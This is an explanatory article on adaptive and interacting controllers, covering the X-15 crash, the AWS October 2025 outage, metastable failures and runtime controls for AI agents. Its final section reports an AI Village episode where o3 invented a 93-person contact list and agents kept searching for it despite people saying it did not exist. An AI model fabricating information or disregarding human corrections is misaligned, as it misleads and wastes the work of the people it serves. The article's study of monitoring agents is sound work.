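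More complicated units tend to need further assumptions. *Model Reference Adaptive Control of Systems with Gain Scheduled Reference Models* (2014) gives each of N connected subsystems its own adaptive controller, but requires the subsystems' effects on one another to be bounded. This is a strong assumption, because two units that drive each other out of control have unbounded effects. The tank proof avoids this assumption by analysing both tanks together, but it covers only a very simple kind of tank.

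### What the proof assumes

Ilchmann and Ryan (2006), in *Adaptive and non-adaptive control without identification*, describe the class of systems for which this kind of controller works. The tanks satisfy its conditions on paper, but real tanks might not:

- The correction must act in a known direction. If someone connects the cooling valve backwards, the controller heats a hot tank, and θ grows faster as the tank gets hotter. Later designs can discover the direction for themselves.
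- The correction must act directly on the rate of change of the measured quantity, with nothing in between to slow it down.
- Any hidden parts of the system must settle by themselves while the controller holds the measured quantity steady. A steady temperature is little comfort if pressure is building up elsewhere in the tank.
- The equipment must be able to deliver whatever correction the controller requests. Suppose each tank's cooling can remove at most 2 degrees per minute. Once both tanks are more than 1.33 degrees too hot, they warm faster than that, and no gain can save them. In the example, they would pass this point on the way to 1.8.
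- The measurements must be free of persistent errors.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because every sensor is a little noisy. Since x² is never negative, θ can only rise, and noise raises it even when the tank is on target. Polderman and Mareels, in *Two scale high gain adaptive control*, point out that the slightest persistent error makes the gain grow without limit. If the thermometer reading fluctuates by 0.1 degrees either way, too fast for the tank to follow, θ rises by 0.01 a minute, or about 14 a day. A steady outside disturbance also raises θ without limit, but more slowly.

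A high gain would be harmless in the ideal tank but dangerous in one that responds late. If the cooling takes six seconds to act, the two tanks become unstable once their gains pass about 15, because each correction arrives after the temperature has changed and pushes it too far the other way. Thermometer noise would raise the gains from 3.30 past this limit in less than a day. The temperature swings would then make x² larger, which would raise the gains further.

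Parts of a machine that respond quickly but not instantly, such as a valve motor or a flexible beam, have a similar effect to a delay. Designers often leave them out of the model because they seem too fast to matter. Examples of adaptive controllers failing for this reason, or because of particular disturbances, go back to 1979, according to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024). The best-known are the counterexamples that Charles Rohrs and colleagues published in the early 1980s. They showed that adaptive controllers with valid stability proofs could become unstable when applied to systems with extra fast dynamics, which the proofs did not cover. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe how making adaptive controllers robust then became the field's main task.

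### The X-15 crash

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control (*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, 2014).

The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space and back, so the effect of its control surfaces changed greatly within minutes. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive system, the MH-96, which raised its feedback gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then tried to hold the gain at that level. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that engineers could design the system without accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics. They later covered one of the tail surfaces with half an inch of experimental heat-shielding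 material, and the aircraft handled as before. Pilots preferred the system to the fixed-gain version for flights out of the atmosphere.

The size of the oscillation was an unreliable basis for setting the gain when the controls reached their limits. The tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second, and large commands could also saturate the electronics. Saturation masked the small oscillations the system was measuring, so the system kept raising the gain when it should have lowered it. The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so a large command in one could leave no control for the other. This coupling made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

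According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the accident started one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, when the motor of a scientific probe in the right wingtip began arcing. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Managers had not required environmental testing of the probe because they did not consider it critical to flight. Warning lights came on, and the aircraft drifted off its heading while the ground controller repeatedly told Adams that the flight looked good.

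Just under four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it about half a minute later, upside down in a steep dive. Within seven seconds the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from these oscillations, but they don't blame adaptive control alone. Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had switched the system off when he took manual control, as the procedure required. The flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission at the first signs of trouble. Even so, protection against a known fault in the adaptive system depended on an extremely busy pilot remembering to turn it off. An automatic switch to a simpler controller would have been better,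 provided it didn't depend on the same disturbed electronics.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) simulates the flight by assuming that the disturbance removed 80% of the effectiveness of one tail surface. The simulation reproduced the drift, the spin and the oscillation, but not the recovery from the spin. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same failure. The controller's design allows for saturation, when control surfaces reach their limits, and it does not adapt to the errors that saturation causes. The paper's conclusion that every X-15 flight would have been safe with this controller goes too far, because Dydek and colleagues chose the 80% figure and an intermittent electrical fault could have had other effects. The simulation is much better evidence for the narrower claim that an adaptive controller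 should account for saturation.

NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* notes that the adaptive control system for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15. NASA tested a prototype on a piloted F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion. According to VanZwieten (2017), the adaptive part made control considerably more robust in test cases without harming performance in the conditions the rocket was designed for.

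### Keeping the gain within limits

One remedy for a drifting gain is leakage, which makes θ fall slowly unless something keeps pushing it up:

dθ/dt = γx² − σθ

Here σ is a small positive number. Leakage keeps the gain bounded, but Polderman and Mareels show that it can stop the system from reaching its target even without noise. With σ = 0.01, the single tank can settle 0.1 degrees from its target with θ at exactly 1, which is just too weak to pull it closer. In other cases the gain repeatedly falls until the system becomes unstable, then recovers. Polderman and Mareels therefore stop the gain from falling and add a second, small adjustment that prevents endless oscillation. They prove that this version reaches the target without disturbances and stays bounded with them, but only for linear systems of the same class.

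A dead zone stops the adaptation while the error is small. If θ changes only when the measured deviation exceeds 0.2 degrees, a fluctuation of 0.1 degrees has no effect on it, but the operator has to accept errors of up to 0.2 degrees. The gain still never falls, so one large disturbance leaves it permanently high. Ilchmann and Ryan report an experiment in which a controller of this type regulated the acidity of a biogas reactor.

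They also describe funnel control, which sets the gain from the current error instead of accumulating it, and makes the gain large only when the error approaches a permitted limit. With a limit of 2 degrees, for example, the gain might be 2 at an error of 1 degree and 10 at an error of 1.8 degrees. This limits the peak temperature as well as the final one, as long as the cooling is powerful enough.

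The most direct remedy is to keep the parameters within set bounds. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that this keeps a simple adaptive system bounded for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. Most earlier answers to Rohrs were qualitative or held only near a particular operating point. A formal guarantee may still be of little use. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) notes that one design from 1988 limited how far disturbances could grow, but the limit rose so quickly with parameter uncertainty that it guaranteed only negligible robustness.

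To bound the gains, the designer must correctly predict how strong the coupling could become, though not where it will come from. For the tanks with the six-second delay, a maximum gain of 10 is safely below 15 and is enough for any coupling below 9. If someone later joins the tanks with a pipe that raises the coupling to 12, the bound keeps the gains too low. Removing the bound would not help, because any shared gain strong enough for the coupling would be too strong for the delay.

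### Controlling software with several goals

Software also has settings that a controller can adjust at run time, such as processor speed or encryption key length. These settings interact, since a longer key improves security but slows the program. Filieri, Hoffmann and Maggio, in *Automated Multi-objective Control for Self-Adaptive Software Design*, built a tool that measures the effects of each setting and generates the controllers. The controllers keep updating their estimates of those effects as the program runs.

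The tool handles conflicts by ranking the goals. It uses some of the settings to meet the most important goal, estimates how that choice affects the next goal, and corrects the remaining error with settings that don't disturb the first goal. It also optimizes one further quantity that has no target.

Filieri and colleagues tested this on an encryption program running on a tablet. Partway through, they cut the energy target to 80% of its default, as if the user had unplugged the tablet. Energy use fell at once. Speed dipped briefly and then returned to its target because the controller switched to shorter keys.

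A radar program was a harder test, with over a billion possible combinations of settings. It had to process each pulse in a twentieth of a second, and halfway through it also had to cut power to 145 watts. Filieri and colleagues compared their method with adapting only the radar software or only the computer it ran on:

| What the controller could adjust | Time per pulse | Power target | Signal quality, compared with default |
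|---|---|---|---|
| Computer only | Almost 30% over target | Reduced power | Not the limiting factor |
| Radar software only | Met | Met | 50% |
| Both together | Met | Met | 75% |

In a third test, the controller divided requests among three services that differed in reliability, speed and cost, and whose behaviour came from random draws. When the reliability target became impossible, the controller got as close as it could and still met the response time target.

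These results show the benefit of adjusting interacting settings together. They are weaker evidence about unplanned interactions, because the tests mostly changed the goals and gave one controller access to all the settings. The stability argument also requires the higher-ranked loops to have settled already, so each loop must run at half the speed of the one above it, and the settling time doubles with every added goal. If the first loop takes one second, ten goals take 512 seconds.

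*SimCA* (Shevtsov, Weyns and Maggio, 2019) deals more directly with components that affect each other unpredictably. One example is a network of sensors that relay each other's messages, so a change in one device alters the traffic through others. Choosing settings for all the devices at once may be too complex, so the method solves the problem in parts and combines the solutions. It met its requirements in tests on this network and on an underwater vehicle. However, the paper excludes the addition of new software modules and the problems that arise when other companies own some of the code, both of which could occur in the house with the fire and leak controllers.

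### Learned models

Engineers can also use a neural network to model the system and update it from measurements. The network will never be exact, so the controller has to tolerate some error. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for systems with random noise when the part missing from the model is no larger than

δ(1 + size of the system's outputs + size of its inputs)

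and δ is below some threshold. A larger network may fit the system better and so reduce the error. But it can also respond more sharply to small changes, which lowers the threshold, so a more accurate model does not necessarily make the controller safer.

The theorem is about single systems, but it suggests how much unknown coupling a learned controller might tolerate. Suppose δ is 0.1 and one of the tanks is on target with its cooling off. The bound then allows an unmodelled effect of up to 0.1 degrees per minute. A neighbouring tank that is 1 degree too hot adds 0.5 degrees per minute, five times the limit, and nothing in the first tank's own measurements would have shown this beforehand.

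## Coordinating several controllers that adapt at once

Large computing services run many controllers at once. One starts extra servers when traffic rises, another slows processors to save electricity, and another replaces machines that crash. As with the two coupled tanks, one controller's corrections can disturb the others. But these corrections are mostly separate steps, such as starting a server, so engineers can also coordinate them with rules about which steps may happen together.

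### The adaptation loop

Most of these controllers follow an adaptation loop, a repeating cycle in which software monitors a system, analyses it, plans a change and carries it out. The four steps share a store of knowledge, so engineers often call the design MAPE-K, after the initials of monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, built such a loop for a simulated underwater survey vehicle with three sensors:

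- Monitor: read how fast each sensor is taking measurements.
- Analyse: calculate whether the vehicle still gets at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres, using at most 120 joules. If it doesn't, look for settings that would.
- Plan: list the steps needed to reach the new settings, such as switching a sensor on or changing speed.
- Execute: send the commands.
- Knowledge: keep the requirements, a model of the vehicle and the latest readings.

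A loop can account for another controller only if its knowledge includes something about that controller or its effects. It usually doesn't, because different teams build the loops.

### How two sound loops fight

Suppose a website has enough traffic to keep 6.5 servers fully busy. A speed controller adds a server whenever the servers are more than 70% busy on average, because pages load slowly above that level. Each server draws 200 watts, and a power controller removes a server whenever the total exceeds 1,900 watts.

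Nine servers are 72% busy, so the speed controller adds a tenth server. Ten servers draw 2,000 watts, so the power controller removes one. The controllers repeat this cycle for as long as the traffic stays the same, because no number of servers satisfies both of their rules. Someone has to decide whether speed or power takes priority, since neither controller has a rule for that.

Loops can also interfere with each other when their goals are compatible. *Component-Based Autonomic Managers for Coordination Control* (Gueye, de Palma and Rutten, 2013) describes a web service with a sizing manager, which matches the number of servers to how busy they are, and a repair manager, which replaces failed machines. If the load balancer that distributes requests among the servers fails, the servers receive no requests. The sizing manager treats this as low demand and removes a server that the service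 will need as soon as the load balancer is back.

Google Mail failed in a similar way in February 2009. According to Tomforde and colleagues, Google took a European data centre out of service for routine maintenance, and other centres were supposed to take over its accounts. But the takeover software was also meant to keep data close to its owners, and one centre after another shut down from overload. The service was out for about 150 minutes.

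### What each coordination design requires

One remedy is to synchronise the loops by letting them share some of their knowledge. For example, the speed controller could record that it is starting a server, and the power controller could wait until the server is running before it measures anything. This stops the loops from reacting to each other's half-finished changes. The designer must know which loops affect the same resources and be able to modify their code. Synchronisation would not resolve the conflict over the tenth server, because the controllers would take turns adding and removing it.

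In a hierarchy, a higher-level manager monitors and adjusts the loops below it. For example, it could raise the power limit to 2,000 watts during working hours and lower the speed target at night. The designer must know how each loop responds to such changes and how important its goal is. Some designs combine the goals into one score, such as a weighted sum of speed and power use. Gueye and colleagues object that people choose the weights by intuition, and that a score is poorly suited to rules such as "these two managers must never act at once".

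Gueye and colleagues prefer a supervisor, a higher-level program that blocks some of the managers' actions so that forbidden combinations never occur. They generate it automatically from the designer's model of each manager's possible states, list of actions the supervisor can block, and list of forbidden combinations.

### Generating a supervisor from models

The method is called discrete controller synthesis. Suppose each of two tasks can be idle, waiting or active, and the rule is that they must never both be active. The synthesis program works roughly as follows:

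1. Combine the models into one that contains every joint state. The two tasks have 3 × 3 = 9.
2. Mark the forbidden states. Here there is one, in which both tasks are active.
3. Mark any state from which an event that the supervisor cannot block could lead to a marked state. Repeat until there are no more to mark.
4. Generate a supervisor that blocks every remaining step into a marked state.

If the supervisor can delay the start of either task, step 3 marks nothing further. The supervisor makes a task wait only while the other one is active, so it blocks no more than the rule requires.

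If both tasks could start without permission, step 3 would mark the initial state, and the program would report that no supervisor can enforce the rule. The designer would then have to relax the rule or give the supervisor more control. If only one task could start without permission, the supervisor would have to keep the other from ever running. That would satisfy the rule, but it is probably not what the designer wanted.

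The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of managers. Ten managers with five states each have almost ten million joint states. Gueye and colleagues therefore keep the models coarse and let designers build supervisors in layers, each relying on the guarantees of the layer below.

They applied the method to the web service with two rules:

- While the load balancer is under repair, do not remove servers.
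- While a server is under repair, do not add servers.

A supervisor that blocked every action by the sizing manager would satisfy both rules, so the compiler allows any action the rules permit.

In the experiments, one Apache web server balanced load across several Tomcat application servers. The traffic rose and then stayed constant for the rest of the run, which lasted about 40 minutes. Gueye and colleagues waited until two Tomcat servers were active and then made a machine fail.

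| What failed | Sizing manager without the supervisor | Sizing manager with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancer | Removed a server, then added one after the repair | Made no change |
| Application server | Added a server, then removed one after the repair | Made no change |

The supervisor prevented two unnecessary changes in each case. But Gueye and colleagues show only one run of each kind, and they plot processor load and the number of servers, not how long users waited. If traffic really increases during a repair, the rule against adding servers will block one that the service needs.

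The method makes it fairly easy to add another manager. Gueye and colleagues added one that varies processor speed, without changing the existing managers. They needed one more model and one more rule, which forbids adding servers until every machine is running at full speed. But the designer still has to foresee and list each harmful combination.

### Learning which components affect each other

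In *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing*, Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer distinguish direct influences between systems from indirect ones. An influence is indirect if one system has no information that the other exists, or cannot observe what it does. Engineers can account for direct influences in a controller's rules, but not for influences nobody has identified.

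*On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning Processes* (Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner, 2019) proposes detecting influences while the system runs and using them in its learning. The system could then adapt to new devices from other manufacturers that its designers did not anticipate.

One way to detect an influence is to look for a statistical link between one component's settings and another's results. In the house with the fire and leak controllers, a log might show that pressure in the sprinkler pipe drops whenever the main valve is closed. Closing the valve for an afternoon of plumbing work would be enough to reveal this, without a fire or a leak. Software could then add the valve's position to the information the fire controller uses.

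The log would not show that sprinklers set off the leak sensor until the sprinklers had run at least once. Rare interactions, including many of the dangerous ones, are therefore hard to learn. Twenty devices also have 380 possible one-way influences, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would report about 19 false links even if no device affected any other. Two devices can also appear linked because both respond to the weather. Software could rule this out by changing one device's settings and watching the other, but some of these experiments, such as closing a water main, are risky.

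Learning is harder still when neighbouring systems are learning too. Kantert and colleagues point out that the best setting for one system may then shift each time another adjusts, and that systems coupled in this way can become unstable. They give automated stock trading as an example.

### Systems that meet for the first time

Some systems have to work together safely from the moment they connect, with no time to learn from experience. Rushby proposes that they exchange descriptions of their data, models of their behaviour, their assumptions and guarantees, and the arguments for their safety. Software on the devices would then:

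1. Match their terms and units, and generate adapters where these differ.
2. Check whether each system's guarantees satisfy the other's assumptions.
3. Generate monitors or wrappers for the cases where they do not.
4. Assemble a safety argument for the combined system.

One of Rushby's examples is a pump that gives a hospital patient a dose of painkiller at the press of a button. To prevent an overdose, the pump stops giving doses once it reaches limits based on a built-in model. The limits are set cautiously, so some patients remain in pain unnecessarily. A pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, can give a more specific warning of an overdose. An app could connect the two devices and adjust the pump's limits according to the patient's oxygen level.

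The app creates new hazards. If it works by blocking button presses when an overdose is approaching, a lost connection removes the protection. If it has to approve every press, a lost connection may leave the patient in pain but does not cause an overdose. Both devices must also be attached to the same patient, and a fault in the app must never create a button press the patient didn't make.

Rushby suggests generating the app's rules by starting from a template and searching for numbers that make it safe. Take the template "allow a dose if blood oxygen is at least C%", and suppose that a dose lowers oxygen by up to 4 percentage points and that oxygen must never fall below 90%. The program first tries C = 90. A checker finds a counterexample, a patient at 91% who could fall to 87%. The program uses this to choose a better value, and at C = 94 the checker finds no counterexample. If the oximeter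 may read 2 points too high, C must be 96.

The result is reliable only if the figure of 4 points is accurate. If another drug makes the patient more sensitive, a dose might lower oxygen by 8 points, and neither device's model would necessarily include that. As Rushby says, automation here moves human expertise into the models rather than eliminating it.

Integration is easy if each device is safe whatever it connects to. It is harder for a farm tractor, which can brake safely with an implement attached only if it has data on the implement's weight, centre of gravity and braking performance. In a 2014 survey, Trapp and Schneider considered only these two kinds of integration feasible. Rushby thought generating monitors and wrappers was also feasible, partly because an SRI project had already generated adapters between incompatible military training simulators.

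The hardest combinations are those that create a new hazard, such as the surgical laser and the anaesthesia machine. Once someone has identified the fire risk, the laser could request less oxygen, and an interlock could keep the laser off until the oxygen level had fallen. But a patient may suddenly need more oxygen, so Rushby would also connect an oximeter that could shut off the laser and restore the supply, or alert the staff.

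### Updating the safety argument after each change

A safety argument may stop being valid when the system changes its own settings. Calinescu and colleagues developed ENTRUST, a method for updating the argument at runtime. Before deployment, engineers verify that the controller cannot get stuck and that it can always reach a failsafe mode. They leave placeholders in the argument for claims that depend on the current settings. Whenever the system adapts, the controller checks the new settings against a probabilistic model and fills the placeholders with the results.

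The underwater vehicle had 21 possible speeds and 7 combinations of active sensors, which gave 147 configurations. The controller checked them all and, from those that met the requirements, chose the one with the best balance of energy use and speed. If it found no configuration that met the requirements within 2 seconds of a change, the vehicle had to stop.

When one sensor slowed down, the vehicle's original settings would have given only 13 accurate measurements every 10 metres instead of the required 20, so the controller replaced that sensor with another and set the speed to 3.2 metres per second. When two sensors slowed down, the vehicle would have taken only 7, so the controller switched to the remaining sensor and reduced the speed to 2.1 metres per second. It also occasionally turned the faulty sensors on briefly to check whether they had recovered.

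The other test system traded currencies, using 12 online services that the controller could combine in 64 ways. If it found no acceptable combination within 2 seconds, it stopped placing orders.

Calinescu and colleagues found that the controllers adapted correctly to every simulated change. Checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system, but the time grows exponentially with the size of the system. A vehicle with six sensors would have 1,323 configurations, and at 10 milliseconds each the check would take about 13 seconds. Many machines, unlike a survey vehicle, cannot stop and wait that long.

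The evidence for ENTRUST comes from tests that the research groups behind it ran on two systems, each with only one high-level adaptation loop. ENTRUST assumes that the rest of the system works correctly and that the system's requirements are right. If a second loop slowed the vehicle to save its battery, the safety argument would still describe the vehicle's earlier speed.

### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

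On 19 and 20 October 2025, a conflict between automated programs disrupted a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the disruption began in Northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that customers and many other AWS services depend on.

Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. The addresses change often as AWS adds capacity and replaces faulty hardware, so AWS automated the updates and split the work between two kinds of program. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a new plan listing which of them should receive traffic and how much. The DNS Enactors apply the latest plan to each endpoint, a name that programs connect to. Three Enactors run independently in different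 groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails.

Two Enactors came into conflict, here called A and B:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and began applying it.
2. A ran into unusually long delays and had to retry several endpoints. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
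4. B then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
5. At about the same time, A reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and replaced B's plan with its own, much older one. A had checked the plan's age only at the start, and the result was now out of date.
6. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was so old. This removed every address for the endpoint and left an empty record.

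The design assumed that a plan that was newer at the start would still be newer when an Enactor applied it, and that a very old plan would no longer be in use. The delay made both assumptions false. Repeating the age check as part of each update would probably have stopped A. A rule against deleting the active plan would have prevented the empty record even if A had gone ahead. Using a single Enactor would have avoided conflicts between Enactors, but updates would have stopped whenever it failed.

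The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and new connections to the database began to fail. The automation could not repair the damage because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying later plans. Engineers identified the problem at 12:38 a.m. and restored the DNS information by 2:25. Connections recovered over the next 15 minutes, as other computers' stored copies of the old record expired.

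### How the outage continued after the database recovered

AWS also rents out virtual machines, which run on its physical servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and checks the server's state every few minutes to keep the lease active. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. Running virtual machines were unaffected, but AWS could not start new ones on a server whose lease had expired.

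When the database came back, the management program tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished, and it queued new ones. It could make no further progress, which AWS calls congestive collapse. Engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several other fixes, they limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the management computers, which emptied their queues. All the leases were active again by 5:28.

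Customers could now start new virtual machines, but a backlog in another system delayed the machines' network settings. Health checks tested some machines before their connections were ready, so the results alternated between failing and healthy, and the service removed working equipment and then put it back. This activity overloaded the health-check system, which delayed further checks and triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers resolved the connection errors by turning off automatic failover.

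DynamoDB was unavailable for less than three hours, but the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. A safeguard in the customer support system also failed. It was designed to bypass an account database when requests to it failed, but the database returned invalid answers instead, which blocked legitimate customers.

AWS disabled the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the conflict and add further protections. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and to slow incoming work when queues grow long. These limits should reduce the damage from many kinds of fault, including unforeseen ones.

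### Failures that outlast their trigger

The collapse of the lease system was a metastable failure, one that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Bronson and colleagues introduced this framework in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). According to Brooker (2021), they consider the feedback loop the root cause because many different triggers can start the same loop. The lease system's trigger ended at 2:25 a.m., but timeouts kept creating more work until engineers intervened. The empty DNS record also persisted, but it did so by blocking its own repair, without a feedback loop.

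*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of such a loop, in which a server handles 3 requests per round. When more than 4 requests are waiting, the excess requests time out and senders submit up to 3 copies, which join the queue one round later. The table applies these rules to a single burst of requests, with no new requests arriving afterwards.

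| Rounds after the burst | Requests waiting after a burst of 9 | Requests waiting after a burst of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 7 |

After the larger burst, the server handles 3 requests each round and 3 copies replace them, so it stays busy forever without doing any useful work. The system does recover from a burst of 9, which is only one request smaller, so a test with that burst would suggest that it always recovers.

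Removing retries altogether would be a poor solution. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud company, reports that recovery mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests changing the order or timing of the work instead. The server could handle original requests before retries, or senders could wait longer after each failed attempt.

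They also explain more generally how components that are stable alone can keep each other unstable. Each component has a number for how far it is from its goal, which its own actions never increase. For a server with Q requests waiting that can handle s per step, the number is

max(0, Q − s)

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, a metastable failure requires a cycle of components in which each can keep the next from reaching its goal or push it further from that goal. Such a cycle does not always cause a failure. Engineers can look for cycles by checking one pair of components at a time, which is much easier than analysing the whole system.

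Like any search of a model, this check can miss what the model leaves out, such as temperature, which designers rarely include. In one incident they cite, an air-conditioning failure made a computer overheat, and a thermal manager put it to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping computer as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot.

### Breaking the cycle by changing the timing

Farahbakhsh and colleagues also analysed an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager kept a minimum number of computers active, and each active computer sent it regular signals called heartbeats. If a computer's heartbeats stopped, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one.

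After some computers crashed, the others became overloaded and missed their heartbeats. The manager put them to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake. Fewer computers now shared the work, so more of them missed heartbeats. By the time the replacements were ready, they were overloaded too. The number of active computers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

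The proposed solution is to delay each sleep command until the replacements are awake:

delay before sleep > time to wake + heartbeat timeout

If waking a computer takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10 seconds, the delay must be more than 70 seconds. The timeout is added because the manager may start waking different computers up to one timeout apart.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that the redesigned manager recovers once the crashes stop. The designer does not need to know that overloaded computers miss heartbeats, so the method can protect against some interactions that nobody has identified. However, the proof assumes that the overload ends as soon as enough computers are active, and the designer must correctly estimate how long computers take to wake. During the AWS outage, new virtual machines failed to start or lacked working network connections for hours, so a delay based on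 normal waking times would have been far too short.

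## Runtime controls for interacting AI agents

The controllers in a computing service follow fixed procedures, so an engineer can list the states and commands of each one. Nobody can write such a list for an AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools in a loop to plan, act and observe the results. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and process insurance claims, and are beginning to connect them to one another.

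*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating such systems and describes where ordinary software testing falls short. People give agents goals in everyday language. A goal such as "escalate appropriately" has no threshold a monitor could check, and its meaning changes from case to case.

An agent can also act differently each time it starts from the same state, so a few successful tests prove little. If two agents interfere with each other in one run out of 200, ten test runs have a 95% chance of missing it. Engineers would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

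Messages cause the most trouble for runtime control. A valve responds only to "open" and "close", but an agent reads whatever text reaches it from another agent, a shared file or a web page, and any of that text may change what the agent does next. Interference can therefore depend on the wording of the text as well as on which components are present.

### Miscoordination and propagation

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examined these problems for the Australian government. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of failure among agents that all belong to one organisation. In miscoordination, agents that are supposed to cooperate misunderstand each other. In propagation, an error, a false belief, private data or a malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent.

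In one example of miscoordination, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that leaves out the departure city and the class of ticket. Most of the company's travellers are executives from head office, so the booking agent assumes their usual details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

Reid and colleagues' main remedy is a structured handoff, in which agents exchange a form with fixed fields instead of free text. If the departure airport is blank, the booking agent has to stop and ask. The form works as a simple runtime monitor for the property "every field has a value". It would not catch a chatbot that filled in the airport field with a guess.

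Propagation happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours on it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The false belief could spread through the shared folder without any further messages, much as the wet floor connected the two controllers in the house.

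A label on each shared file showing which agent made it and what evidence it used would have distinguished the empty file from a real list. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. The AI Village already had models from several companies, and Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A vote among agents is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

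They also recommend checking the final output against the user's original request, because each agent may do its own part correctly and still contribute to the wrong result. They cite a study of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

### How much failure comes from specification and coordination

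The best-known figures on why teams of agents fail come from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in 2025. Six experts helped identify its 14 failure modes from records of seven popular agent frameworks working on more than 200 tasks. Specification problems made up a little over 40% of the failures, coordination problems made up about a third, and the rest were failures to check the work properly.

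The 40% of failures classed as specification problems include not only badly written instructions but also agents that disobeyed clear instructions, repeated steps or lost track of the conversation. The systems ran mostly on GPT-4-generation models, which current models far outperform, so the shares may well have changed.

They also depend on which failures the list can describe. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with problems developers had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found that 63% were of types with no counterpart in MAST. Many of the reported problems arose while people were building, connecting and maintaining the systems.

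People disagree about what caused a failure even when they choose from a fixed list of categories. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds independently sorted failures into four categories based on MAST. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *AgentAsk* (2025) reports 0.84 for an audit of 824 logs, but its annotators labelled single messages and went through several rounds of discussion. The audit identified errors passed along a chain of agents as a fundamental cause of failure.

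Poor specification and poor coordination are both common, but the evidence is too weak to say which is more common in today's systems. A single failure can also involve both. In the travel example, the chatbot sent an incomplete request, and the booking agent failed to ask for the missing details.

### Enforcing rules on an agent's actions

A structured handoff controls what agents tell each other. Other designs control what an agent does, whatever message prompted it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, created a small language for writing such rules. One of their examples covers an assistant that can transfer money:

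- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
- Enforce: ask the user to inspect the transfer.

The trigger is an event, and the check is a list of conditions that must all be true before the rule takes effect. Each condition is a short piece of ordinary code. For example, a rule that stops a robot from pouring water over a laptop compares the target with a list of things that may get wet.

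Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, a popular toolkit for making agents. LangChain runs a loop that gets the next action from the language model, carries it out and returns the result. AgentSpec intercepts this loop before an action, after the result comes back, and when the agent signals that the task is finished. The model can propose any action, but LangChain does not carry it out until AgentSpec has checked the rules.

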